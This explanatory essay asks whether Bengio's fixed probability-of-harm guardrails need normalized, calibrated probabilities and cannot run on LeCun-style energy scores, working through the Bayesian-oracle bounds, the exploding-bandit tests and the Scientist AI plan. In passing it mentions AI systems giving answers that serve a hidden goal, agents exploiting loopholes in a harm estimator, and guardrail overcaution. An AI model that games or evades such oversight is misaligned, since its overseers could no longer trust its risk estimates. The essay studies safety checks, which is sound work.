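# Why a fixed limit on the probability of harm needs normalized probabilities, not energy scores

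## What are a probability-of-harm threshold and an energy score?

A probability-of-harm threshold is a safety rule for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Before the system acts, a check estimates how likely the action is to cause a specified harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a fixed number. An energy score is a number that a model gives to a possible outcome. Lower scores mean the outcome fits the situation better, but the units mean nothing by themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, wants capable AI systems to be subject to probability-of-harm thresholds. Yann LeCun, of New York University, wants systems that plan with energies and cost functions, and he regards probabilities as a burden to avoid where possible. A few definitions and some short arithmetic are enough to work out whether Bengio's kind of threshold could be applied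 to LeCun's kind of model.

### The guardrail and its rule

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a possible action and its context and determines whether the action is admissible. The context is the information available to the system at that moment, such as the current state of its surroundings and the history so far. The variable H equals 1 if a specified harm occurs and 0 if it does not, and people choose what that harm is. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deployed system having reduced people's ability to inspect it, retrain it or shut it down.

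With x for the context and a for the action, the rule is:

reject a if P(H = 1 | x, a) > C

The left-hand side is the probability of harm given the context and the action, and C is the rejection threshold. Nobody knows the true probability, so a working guardrail has to use an estimate. Much of the 2024 paper is about how one could use such estimates to compute upper bounds on the true probability.

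Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that tests before release are spot checks. Developers learn that something is wrong when a system fails a test, but they learn much less when it passes, because conditions after release may differ, attackers may try things the testers did not think of, and the system may recognize that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. A guardrail checks each proposed action individually, which is a narrower and perhaps more tractable problem.

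### Why anyone wants a fixed number

The simplest way to set C is to compare the cost of a block with the cost of the harm. Weather forecasters have done this calculation since the 1960s. In one example from *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014), Palmer and Richardson consider a regional governor who must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city ahead of a possible hurricane. Evacuation costs b whether or not the storm arrives, while staying put leads to a large loss L only if the storm hits. If the probability of a hit is p, the expected loss from staying put is pL, so evacuation is worthwhile when pL > b, or p > b/L.

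For a guardrail, the precaution is blocking the action. Suppose a block causes a loss of 1 unit (a delay, an annoyed user) and the harm causes a loss of 1,000. Then C = 1/1,000 = 0.001. An action with a harm probability of 0.0005 has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the loss from blocking it, so it should go ahead. At a probability of 0.005, the expected loss is 5, so the action should be blocked. If the harm caused a loss of a million units instead, C would fall to one in a million. "Fixed" therefore means fixed for given stakes, and different harms can have different thresholds. C does not depend on the model that produces the estimate or on how the action compares with the available alternatives.

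Machine-learning researchers call this reasoning cost-sensitive learning. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the principle of making the decision with the lowest expected cost, and computes that expectation from conditional probabilities. The principle still applies if blocking has a cost b only when the action would have been harmless. The expected cost of blocking is then (1 − p)b, and the threshold becomes b/(b + L). In the example, this changes the threshold from 1/1,000 to 1/1,001, and for serious harms the difference is too small to matter.

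The formula has two weaknesses. It needs b and L in the same units, and Palmer and Richardson concede that the loss in a disaster includes human suffering, which someone has to put a number on. It also minimizes the average loss, which may not be the right goal when the worst case is very bad. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, worked through a month of daily warnings about a hazard that strikes one day in thirty and costs ten times as much as protection against it. The average total loss was lowest when the forecaster raised a false alarm on about 8% of the harmless days, but the best rate for limiting losses in the rare, very bad months was 23%. Someone who cares mostly about avoiding catastrophe should therefore set C somewhat below b/L, though C is still a probability.

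Risks also pile up over repeated actions. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated gambling game of at most 25 turns, in which the machine explodes, and the game ends, if a payout is too large. As a yardstick they included a guardrail that cheats: it uses the true probability of an explosion. With a small C this guardrail let almost no explosions through. With C = 0.1 explosions were common, even though its probabilities were exactly right. Bengio and colleagues give the arithmetic in a footnote. If every action has a 0.1 chance of harm, the chance of getting through 25 of them unharmed is 0.9 multiplied by itself 25 times, or about 0.07, so the chance of harm somewhere along the way is

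1 − (1 − 0.1)^25 ≈ 0.93

A limit that looks cautious for one action can therefore be too high for a sequence. At 0.001 per action, the chance of at least one harm is about 2.5% over 25 actions and about 63% over 1,000. The same formula can be solved for the per-action limit, and keeping the total below 1% over 25 actions requires a limit of about 0.0004. These figures assume that each action carries the stated risk regardless of how the earlier ones went. Without that assumption, a designer can still divide a limit on total risk among the actions, because the chance of at least one harm is never more than the sum of the separate chances. Scores that only rank actions from better to worse don't allow any of these calculations.

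Older industries set explicit numerical limits on risk. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Aviation has a standard of one in a billion. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which cites that standard, finds that no major jurisdiction has yet set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. Developers of the most advanced systems mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", when applied to help with biological weapons, describe a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing misuse limits on expected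 harm, the weather forecasters' pL, but finds the evidence on biological risks too thin to support a number.

Society-wide limits of this kind apply to a plant or a product over a year, while C applies to one action, so the two can differ enormously. If a system takes a million actions a year under an annual limit of 1 in 10,000, dividing that limit evenly allows each action a probability of harm of only 1 in 10 billion. It's far from clear that anyone can estimate probabilities that small. But most actions carry no appreciable risk, so the designer can allocate nearly all of the annual limit to the few that do.

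A fixed level has one more property that matters for safety: it can reject everything. Imagine an agent with three possible actions, whose chances of harm are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. A rule that picks the safest action picks the one at 0.2. A guardrail with C = 0.001 rejects all three, and the agent has to stop. In the gambling game, the episode ends when this happens. Choosing the best option always lets one option through, however bad the whole field is. (Stopping has to be a safe thing to do, which is plausible for a chatbot that declines a question and less so for a car at speed.)

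### Energies and how they become probabilities

An energy-based model assigns a number E(x, y) to each pairing of an observed situation x with a possible answer or outcome y. By convention, low energy means that x and y are compatible. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a photograph x and a set of labels y such as "animal", "truck" and "airplane". The model classifies the photograph by computing the energy of each label and choosing the label with the lowest. A robot that must steer left, steer right or go straight can choose in the same way. Training only has to make the energy of the correct answer lower than the energies of the others, by any amount.

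Unlike probabilities, energies can be negative or larger than 1, and they need not sum to any fixed total. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, stresses that only differences between energies carry meaning, because adding the same constant to every energy doesn't change how strongly the model favors one option over another.

The usual bridge from energies to probabilities is the Gibbs distribution, a formula from statistical physics:

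p(y | x) = exp(−βE(x, y)) / Z(x)

The expression exp(−βE) means the constant e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power −βE. It turns each energy into a positive weight that is larger when the energy is lower. The partition function, Z(x), is the sum of these weights over all possible outcomes, or the integral if the outcomes form a continuum. Dividing by Z(x), which is called normalization, makes the probabilities sum to 1. The positive constant β, called the inverse temperature, sets how strongly a difference in energy affects the difference in probability.

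In an invented example, a household robot is about to carry a pot of hot soup across a kitchen. Its model distinguishes three outcomes and gives them energies of 1, 3 and 6. Only scalding someone counts as harm.

| Outcome | Energy | Weight at β = 1 | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup arrives | 1 | 0.36788 | 0.8756 | 0.98197 |
| The soup spills on the floor | 3 | 0.04979 | 0.1185 | 0.01799 |
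| The soup scalds someone | 6 | 0.00248 | 0.0059 | 0.00004 |
| Sum | | Z = 0.42015 | 1 | 1 |

At β = 1, the weight of the harmful outcome is exp(−6) = 0.00248. Dividing it by Z = 0.42015 gives a harm probability of about 0.0059, nearly six times the threshold of 0.001, so the guardrail blocks the action. At β = 2, the weights become exp(−2), exp(−6) and exp(−12), Z falls to 0.13782, and the harm probability is about 0.000045, so the guardrail lets the robot proceed. The energies and their order are the same in both cases, so a system that only looks for the most compatible outcome would find the same one both times. As β grows, nearly all the probability goes to the outcome with the lowest energy, and as β approaches zero, the probability of each of the three outcomes approaches one third.

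With three outcomes, anyone can compute Z by hand. If y ranges over all possible images, or all possible futures of a room, the sum has more terms than any computer could add up, and for most models no shortcut exists. This is the main practical objection to normalizing. In his 2006 tutorial slides, *Energy-Based Models*, LeCun calls the "partition function problem" one of the two big problems of machine learning.

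### Calibration

Both columns of probabilities in the table sum to 1, but at most one of them can be right about the soup. The guardrail therefore needs probabilities that are calibrated as well as normalized. A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 1% of the events to which it gives a 1% probability happen. Suppose a forecaster works in a place where it rains one day in ten, and every day announces a 50% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain. These probabilities are normalized but badly calibrated.

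The b/L rule weighs the loss L by the probability of harm, so it works only if that probability matches how often harm really occurs. If actions rated at 0.0005 in fact cause harm one time in fifty, a threshold of 0.001 allows them even though their real risk is twenty times the limit. LeCun and colleagues make the same point about the Gibbs formula. Whether it yields good estimates depends on how the energies were learned from data, and converting them to probabilities doesn't improve the estimates. (They also call energies "uncalibrated", but they mean that the units are arbitrary, which is not the statistical sense of the word.) LeCun writes in his slides that for training to produce good estimates, "differences of energies must be just so". In the soup example, the gap of 5 between the best outcome and the harmful one has to be correct for the chosen β, whereas a planner would need to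 know only which outcome has the lower energy.

Probability estimates must separate dangerous actions from safe ones as well as be calibrated. If one action in 2,000 causes harm, a model that gives every action a probability of 0.0005 is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.001 then allows every harmful action. Calibration is also slow to check when probabilities are small. Among 10,000 actions with a true harm probability of 0.001, we expect only ten harms, barely enough to distinguish a correct estimate from one that is off by a factor of two.

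Some guardrails use log-odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, the soup robot's 0.0059 has about −5.1, and 0.001 has about −6.9. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e. Since log-odds rise whenever the probability rises, a limit on one is equivalent to a limit on the other. The guardrail in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues instead limits how much an answer raises the log-odds of harm compared with giving no answer.

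### Who stands where

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, now represents Bengio's side of the disagreement. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the aim as an AI that makes honest predictions about the world without pursuing goals of its own. In the accompanying paper, "honest" means calibrated, fair and non-strategic, so that the system's answers depend on its data and starting assumptions and never on what the answers might bring about. Such a predictor could serve as the guardrail for other, more active systems. Bengio and colleagues say that an honest predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor or its starting assumptions are bad.

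LeCun's position has changed little in twenty years. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) advised fellow scientists to abandon probabilistic models in favour of energy-based ones. His proposed systems predict the consequences of imagined actions and search for a sequence that achieves a task at the lowest cost. AMI Labs, the company where he now pursues this, promises planning "subject to safety guardrails". Bengio also uses the word "guardrails", but for a different mechanism. In LeCun's lecture, they are extra cost terms inside the search that penalize certain predicted states.

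The 2006 tutorial gives reasons for this preference, but its case is narrower than the lecture's advice. LeCun and colleagues concluded there that probabilistic modelling is costly, and that builders should do without it unless their task really calls for probabilities. They explained that choosing an action requires only that the best one has the lowest energy. Detection, such as deciding whether an image contains a face, requires a cut-off on the energy, which the builders generally do not know when they build the system. They reserved probabilities for cases in which the output goes to a human decision maker or to a separately built system. A guardrail is much closer to those cases. It compares a number with a cut-off, as detection does, but people set that cut-off according to the stakes before anyone has trained a model, and they may never see the model.

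## How does the Bayesian-oracle guardrail use its probabilities?

Several theories of how the world works can fit the same data and still disagree about whether an action is dangerous. A guardrail needs a single number to compare with C, so its designers need a way to handle the disagreement. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and colleagues, posted in 2024 and published at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence) works out several. The "oracle" is an idealized machine that can do all the necessary probability calculations. Only some of the quantities in those calculations must be normalized, so whether energies could replace them depends on the step.

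### Theories and the committee

A theory, in this setting, is one complete hypothesis about how the world produces observations. It gives a probability to every possible observation, and a probability of harm for every context and action. Before any data arrive, each theory has a starting weight called its prior, and the priors sum to 1. Bayes' rule then updates the weights:

P(τ | D) = P(τ) P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) P(D | τ′)

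Here τ is a theory and D is the data. The likelihood, P(D | τ), is the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. Dividing by the sum over all theories makes the updated weights, called the posterior, add up to 1, and the partition function does the same for energies. Suppose a coin is fair under one theory and lands heads 90% of the time under another, and each theory has a prior of 0.5. After three heads, the likelihoods are 0.125 and 0.729, so the posterior is about 0.15 for the fair coin and 0.85 for the biased one.

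Bengio and colleagues explain their approach with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Using the committee's highest estimate of an action's risk avoids underestimating it, because the correct member's estimate can't be higher. An average of the estimates can be too low. Suppose nine of ten members put the chance of harm at zero and the tenth puts it at 0.005. The average is 0.0005, which passes a threshold of 0.001, but if the tenth member is right, the action carries five times the permitted risk.

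If the set of hypotheses is large enough, some hypothesis will give a high probability of harm for any action. The highest estimate is therefore useful only if some hypotheses are excluded, and the posterior is the natural way to decide which ones to keep.

### A bound for independent data

The easier of the paper's two cases assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, like rolls of the same die. The posterior probability of the true theory then approaches 1 as data accumulate, provided its prior was above zero, the theories form a countable list and no two are identical.

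The guardrail for this case (Proposition 3.3 in the paper) multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm from the proposed action under that theory. It selects the theory with the largest product and compares that theory's probability of harm, rather than the product, with C. We can call this the weighted-maximum rule.

With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight. The rule chooses the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm, so the chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's. Since its weight is no larger, its probability of harm must be at least as large as the true one.

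The paper gives no general figure for how much data is enough, but it does describe how fast the true theory gains weight relative to a rival. With each observation, the logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's weight to the rival's grows on average by the relative entropy between the two theories, which measures how differently they predict the data. If the relative entropy is 0.001, two theories that start with equal weight need about 6,900 observations before the average lead corresponds to 1,000 to 1. Theories that differ only about rare events are slow to separate, and a guardrail against catastrophe deals mostly with rare events.

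### When earlier events affect later data

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that independence is an unrealistic assumption, because an agent's actions change what it observes next. Without it, the true theory's weight need not approach 1, and a wrong theory can keep a higher weight forever. They can still prove that, for any δ between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior. With a prior of 0.25 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% probability that the weight never falls below 0.0125.

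Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of the true theory's weight to the price of a stock whose holders can't expect to profit. If such a stock had more than a 1-in-20 chance of ever rising twentyfold, a buyer could make money on average by waiting for the rise and selling, so the chance is at most 1 in 20. They also construct an example in which the floor on the true theory's weight is about as low as the theorem allows, so no general argument could raise it much.

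Two bounds on harm follow from this. The weaker one (Proposition 4.3) is the largest product of a theory's weight and its probability of harm, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. That divisor is usually tiny, so the bound can easily exceed 1, where it is useless.

The stronger bound (Proposition 4.5) uses a set of plausible theories, chosen by ranking all theories from highest to lowest posterior weight. A theory belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it, where the designer picks α between 0 and 1. Individual weights fall and the combined weight rises down the ranking, so the designer can stop at the first theory that fails this test. The guardrail rejects an action if any theory in the set gives it a probability of harm above C. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least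 1 − δ the true theory is always in the set. The highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm, for every action and context.

The invented example of the robot with the hot soup shows how much the rules can differ. The robot's observations so far have ruled out all but four theories about the kitchen.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product | Weight as a share of the running total |
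|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 1 |
| Damp floor | 0.30 | 0.0006 | 0.00018 | 0.333 |
| Loose tile | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.00032 | 0.082 |
| Faulty gripper | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.00020 | 0.020 |

Suppose the limit C is 0.001. The weighted average of the theories' probabilities of harm is 0.00076, so under the averaging rule the robot may proceed. The weighted-maximum rule selects the loose-tile theory, whose probability of harm is 0.004, so the guardrail rejects the action. With α = 0.1, the plausible set contains only the dry-floor and damp-floor theories. The highest probability of harm among them is 0.0006, so the guardrail allows the action. With α = 0.05, the set also includes the loose-tile theory, and the guardrail rejects the action.

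If all four theories started with a prior of 0.25 and the designer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0125. A value of 0.01 meets this condition and adds the faulty-gripper theory to the set. A value of 0.1 would give just under 60% confidence. The weak bound at 95% confidence is 0.00032/0.0125, or about 0.026, more than twice the risk under the most pessimistic theory on the list.

The threshold C = b/L, the loss from a block divided by the loss from the harm, comes from comparing expected losses, so the probability to compare with it is the average across theories. A guardrail that instead compares C with the probability of harm under the worst plausible theory will block some actions that the expected-loss calculation would allow. The designer accepts these extra blocks to get a bound that holds even when the correct theory is in the minority.

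### Which quantities have to be normalized

Suppose a designer forgets the denominator in Bayes' rule, and all four weights in the kitchen come out seven times too large.

| Rule | Estimate with correct weights | Estimate with weights seven times too large |
|---|---|---|
| Average over theories | 0.00076 | 0.0053 |
| Weighted maximum | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Weak bound, δ = 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.18 |
| Plausible set, α = 0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
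| Plausible set, α = 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The weighted-maximum rule depends only on which product is largest, and multiplying every product by seven doesn't change that. Membership in the plausible set depends on the ratio between one weight and a sum of weights, so the factor of seven cancels. The average and the weak bound both change, and the new average leads to a different verdict. If the weights had been too small, the average could have allowed a dangerous action.

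This is better news for energies than one might expect. Two of the rules can run on relative weights, with no sum over all possible theories. (The guarantee for the plausible set still depends on the true theory's prior, which has to be a proper probability, because the designer uses it to choose α.)

The probabilities of harm must be normalized because every rule ends by comparing one, either from a single theory or averaged over many, with the fixed limit C. If they came in arbitrary units, the weighted-maximum rule would still select a theory, but the comparison with C would be meaningless. The paper gives an example of how a theory could calculate its probability of harm: multiply its probability for each possible next state by the probability that the state is harmful, then add the results. If the theory gave energies for the next states instead, this sum would need a partition function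 for each combination of current state and action.

The likelihoods must be normalized too, which is easier to miss. For each theory, the probabilities of all possible next observations must sum to 1 (or integrate to 1, if observations are continuous). Bengio and colleagues rely on this to show that the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight doesn't rise on average. Its expected value after the next observation is at most its present value multiplied by a weighted average of the theories' totals, which are all 1. If a wrong theory had half the posterior weight and a total of 1.105, the expected inverse weight could rise by about 5% at the next observation, and the lower bound on the true theory's weight would no longer be guaranteed.

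The effect compounds as observations accumulate. For example, two theories fit the data equally well and start with equal weights, but for a proposed action the relaxed theory puts the probability of harm at 0.0002 and the cautious theory puts it at 0.02. A designer has stored both as energy functions and uses exp(−energy) as the likelihood, without dividing by Z. The relaxed theory's energies all happen to be lower by 0.1. This shift is harmless within a single theory, but when the two theories are compared, it multiplies the relaxed theory's relative weight by e^0.1, or about 1.105, at every observation. After 100 observations the factor is e^10, and the relaxed theory is ahead by about 22,000 to 1.

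With α = 0.01, the cautious theory drops out of the plausible set at the 46th observation. Until then, the guardrail rejects the action because that theory's harm probability of 0.02 exceeds the limit C of 0.001. From then on, it uses only the relaxed theory's 0.0002 and allows the action. After 100 observations, the weighted-maximum rule also selects the relaxed theory, and the average harm probability has fallen from 0.0101 to 0.0002. All three rules now permit an action that, on the evidence, is as likely as not to carry twenty times the allowed risk. The weak bound falls from 0.4 to 0.008, which is still high enough to reject the action. But if the cautious theory is correct, 0.008 is no longer a valid bound, because the true harm probability is 0.02.

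The error grows with more data, which would normally help a guardrail. Dividing each theory's exp(−energy) by that theory's own Z removes the error exactly. The designer could skip the division if every theory had the same Z, but there is no reason to expect that of separately trained energy functions.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in the gambling game with the exploding machine. The machine has ten arms, and each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, which the agent can see. A hidden list specifies which features pay. An arm's average payout is the number of paying features it has, and payouts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Since each of the ten features either pays or doesn't, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists. Each list is a theory with a prior of 1/1,024, and a computer can calculate the posterior exactly.

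The agent tends to choose arms with higher expected payouts, with some randomness. Bengio and colleagues set the payout limit that triggers an explosion close to the average payout they expected from the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. They wanted the game to resemble situations in which profit conflicts with safety.

"Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?" compares four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at different values of C, the limit on the probability of harm: the weighted-maximum rule, the plausible-set rule with several values of α, the average over theories, and a yardstick that uses the true theory. The averaging guardrail had no explosions when C was small. At larger C it had many, and generally collected less reward than the yardstick.

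The plausible-set rule depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, only the leading theory or a few near it counted, so the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. The extra risk raised the reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 episodes ended so early that the reward fell again. With α close to 0, almost every theory counted and the guardrail rejected almost everything, so explosions and rewards were both low even at the larger values of C. At intermediate values of α, the rule performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the simple average. The weighted-maximum rule was about as conservative as the plausible-set rule with a low α, although the game violates its assumptions because the data are not independent and two different hidden lists can amount to the same theory.

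The game is a poor test of whether the added complexity improves much on an average, though I might infer from the middle range that it doesn't.

The candidate theories always included the true one, all had equal prior probability, and the posterior was computed exactly. A worst-case rule can help most when those conditions fail.

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the highest figure in the plausible set was an overestimate. They let an agent pull arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail and no explosions to cut the episodes short. The theory guarantees an overestimate at least 1 − α/P(true theory) of the time, which is 1 − 1,024α here. For any α above about 0.001, that number is negative and guarantees nothing. The measured frequency was far above the guarantee at larger α. But for actions with a true explosion probability of 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate.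 The high overall frequency came from the less dangerous actions, where an overestimate matters least.

The game also avoids the problem of the shifted energies. All 1,024 theories describe payouts with bell curves of the same width, so they share the same normalizing constant. This constant cancels when any two theories are compared, so a designer could leave it out without affecting the comparison or noticing the omission.

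### What if the true theory is missing?

All of the bounds require the true theory to have a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise, using a fair coin and two theories, one that the coin is biased toward heads and one that it is equally biased toward tails. The posterior never settles on either theory, and it comes arbitrarily close to certainty about each of them infinitely often. If only one of the theories gave a high probability of harm, a guardrail could keep switching between blocking an action and allowing it, even though nothing in the world had changed.

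For independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy. This is only a partial reply, because closeness here measures how well a theory predicts observations. A theory can predict ordinary days in the kitchen better than the available alternatives and still be badly wrong about scalds.

Another reply is to consider a vast range of theories. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* suggests representing hypotheses as computer programs of any length and giving shorter programs more prior weight. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adopts a similar prior for its planned "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. Each additional bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability.

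A prior like that makes it much more plausible that the true theory is somewhere on the list, but it requires a very small α. If describing the true theory takes 100 bits, its prior is around 2^−100, or 8 × 10^−31. For 99% confidence, α must then be below about 8 × 10^−33. With α that small, the plausible set could contain an enormous number of theories, and at least one would probably predict harm from a given action. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, and note that simple theories may classify harmless actions as harmful however much data has accumulated. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior to the agent. They also hope to find bounds that need only partial theories, like the cautious stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong before a risky decision.

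Bengio and colleagues changed their definition of safety in their 2026 paper, which puts a limit on log-odds. They now define safety relative to the posterior instead of the true theory, so their argument doesn't cover cases where the posterior is wrong.

### Computing the posterior

Even with the right theories on the list, nobody can calculate exact posteriors for anything like the real world. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network in advance to estimate them, a method called amortized inference. They concede that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. A guardrail would also have to search for the most cautious plausible theory each time the agent proposed an action.

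The 2025 paper compares the training problem to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where each position represents a theory and its altitude represents that theory's probability. The explorer can compare the heights of any two places but can never be sure of having found every peak. This kind of training needs only relative weights, so the network can learn from the prior times the likelihood without the sum over all theories, though the likelihoods still have to be right.

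Missing a peak is the more dangerous error because, as Bengio points out, a system that misses a good hypothesis can be confidently wrong about harm, while one that wrongly includes a bad hypothesis may only become more cautious than necessary. He proposes making sure the system considers every theory that people have already written down, but that would not help with a danger nobody has thought of.

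Bengio and colleagues describe a further effect of limited computing power. When a theory takes a lot of computation to apply, a network will tend to underestimate the likelihood that the theory assigns to the data, which will lower the theory's posterior weight. They consider this bias mostly sensible. For example, the equations of quantum physics are impractical for predicting the behavior of large molecules, so the system would come to rely on approximate theories from chemistry.

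The same bias is more worrying for a guardrail. If the network underestimates a theory's likelihood by 10% at each observation, the errors compound to a factor of about 38,000 over 100 observations, slightly more than in the shifted-energy example. A detailed theory that correctly predicts an unusual accident could drop out of the plausible set just because its likelihood was hard to calculate. So the approximation errors have to be small, or at least similar across theories, even if each theory is normalized in principle.

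The 2024 paper leaves open how to correct for such errors and how to keep an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. The 2025 paper suggests putting a confidence interval around the estimated probability and using a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. For example, an estimate of 0.0006 would pass a C of 0.001, but a cautious designer would reject the action if the interval ran from 0.0002 to 0.002. This only deals with errors that the system can detect in its own estimates, because an interval that the network computes from the theories it has found will not reflect the ones it has missed.

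### The threshold in the Scientist AI plan

The Scientist AI has a world model, which generates theories and their posterior weights, and an "inference machine", a neural network that answers questions by approximating the average over those theories. To check another AI's proposed output, the Scientist AI generates plausible interpretations of a safety instruction and estimates the probability that the output violates at least one of them. It rejects the output if the estimate is above the threshold. In the near term, Bengio and colleagues would build the guardrail by fine-tuning an existing language model to give short explanations for its risk estimates.

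Limiting the probability of violating "at least one" reading keeps some of the caution of the 2024 rules. Suppose an instruction has two plausible readings, and an action has a 0.0007 chance of violating each. If the two violations can't happen together, the chance of violating at least one is 0.0014, so a guardrail with C = 0.001 rejects the action, even though it would pass under either reading alone.

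The plan adds a second check, on the question itself. The probability of harm given a premise X is a ratio:

P(H = 1 | X) = P(H = 1 and X) / P(X)

If X is impossible, the numerator and denominator of the ratio are both zero, so the ratio doesn't determine an answer. Training doesn't determine one either, because every answer satisfies the training objective equally well. Bengio and colleagues worry that the system could then choose answers whose effects serve a hidden goal. The guardrail should therefore reject contradictory questions.

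Premises that are merely very unlikely also cause trouble. If P(X) is one in a billion and the probability of X together with harm is one in ten billion, the risk given X is 0.1. An error of one in ten billion in the joint probability could turn that 0.1 into zero. With a premise of probability 0.5, the same error would change the answer by only 2 in 10 billion. A capable AI that faces a conflict between a user's request and a safety rule might arrive at such a far-fetched premise, so the plan also allows the guardrail to reject questions whose premise has a probability below some small threshold, especially if harm could result.

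Bengio and colleagues don't say how small the premise's probability, P(X), must be, and a fixed cut-off would be hard to choose because any sufficiently detailed description is improbable. For example, a hundred independent facts about an ordinary kitchen, each with a probability of 0.5, have a joint probability of 2^−100. A workable check would have to distinguish a strange premise from one that is only long. It would also need P(X) to be normalized over everything that the premise might have been.

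## What goes wrong when the limit is set on raw energy?

Computing the partition function takes the most computation when turning energies into probabilities, so a designer might skip it and put the limit on the energies themselves. The guardrail would then reject any action for which some harmful outcome has an energy below a fixed cut-off K. It would only have to search for the harmful outcome with the lowest energy, instead of summing over outcomes.

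### Harm weight and safe weight

To compare this rule with a limit on probability, it helps to split the partition function for an action a into two parts. The harm weight, Z_H(a), is the sum of exp(−βE) over the harmful outcomes, and the safe weight, Z_S(a), is the same sum over the harmless ones. Every outcome belongs to one group or the other, so

P(H = 1 | a) = Z_H(a) / (Z_H(a) + Z_S(a))

The formula omits the context x, which stays the same throughout. For the robot with the hot soup at β = 1, the harm weight is 0.00248 and the safe weight is 0.36788 + 0.04979 = 0.41767, so the probability of harm is 0.0059, as before. This probability depends only on the ratio of the two weights. With C = 0.001, the guardrail should reject an action when its harm weight is more than 1/999 of its safe weight.

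The cut-off K applies only to the harmful outcome with the lowest energy. That energy is 5 in every row of the following table.

| Harmful outcomes | Safe outcomes | β | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at energy 5 | One at energy 0 | 1 | 0.0067 |
| One at energy 5 | One at energy 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One at energy 5 | One at energy 0 | 0.5 | 0.076 |
| One at energy 5 | One at energy 0 | 2 | 0.000045 |
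| 1,000 at energy 5 | One at energy 0 | 1 | 0.87 |

The rule gives the same result in all five cases for any value of K, even though the probabilities range from less than one in 20,000 to 87%.

### Energies have no fixed zero

The first two rows differ only in the energy of the safe outcome. Harm has energy 5 in both, but its probability is low when the safe outcome has much lower energy and one half when the safe outcome also has energy 5.

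Adding a number c(a) to the energies of all the outcomes of an action multiplies both weights by exp(−βc(a)). This factor cancels in the formula, so the probability of harm stays the same even though every energy changes. *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) works through the consequences for models that choose from a list of options, such as the right department for a customer's complaint. An offset that depends only on the input changes neither the model's choices nor the usual training losses, so training doesn't determine it. But it can change whether an energy is above or below a fixed level. LeCun and colleagues likewise concluded in 2006 that with the negative log-likelihood, the standard loss in probabilistic training, you can't judge an answer by its own energy without considering the energies of all the other answers.

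This proves that no fixed K can enforce a fixed C. If an action's probability of harm is above C, adding a large enough constant to all its energies raises the lowest harmful one above K. The probability hasn't changed, so the guardrail should still reject the action, but the rule now allows it. If an action's probability of harm is below C but not zero, subtracting a large enough constant from all its energies brings the lowest harmful one below K, and the rule rejects an action that it should allow. The argument holds for any values of K and β, and for any C between 0 and 1.

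A trained model has definite energies, but another model whose energies differ only by added constants would fit the data equally well, and nothing in training favors the one for which K happens to work. The likely error is also in the unsafe direction. In an unfamiliar room, a model might give high energies to every outcome, harmful and harmless alike. The harmful ones would then clear the cut-off, so the guardrail would be most permissive in the situations the model has learned least about.

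Using a different summary of the harmful energies, such as their average or the harm weight itself, doesn't help. Suppose two actions each have one harmful outcome, at energy 5, and one safe outcome, at −3 for the first action and −1 for the second. At β = 1, their probabilities of harm are 0.0003 and 0.0025. A guardrail with C = 0.001 should allow the first and block the second, but any rule that uses only the harmful energies must allow both or block both.

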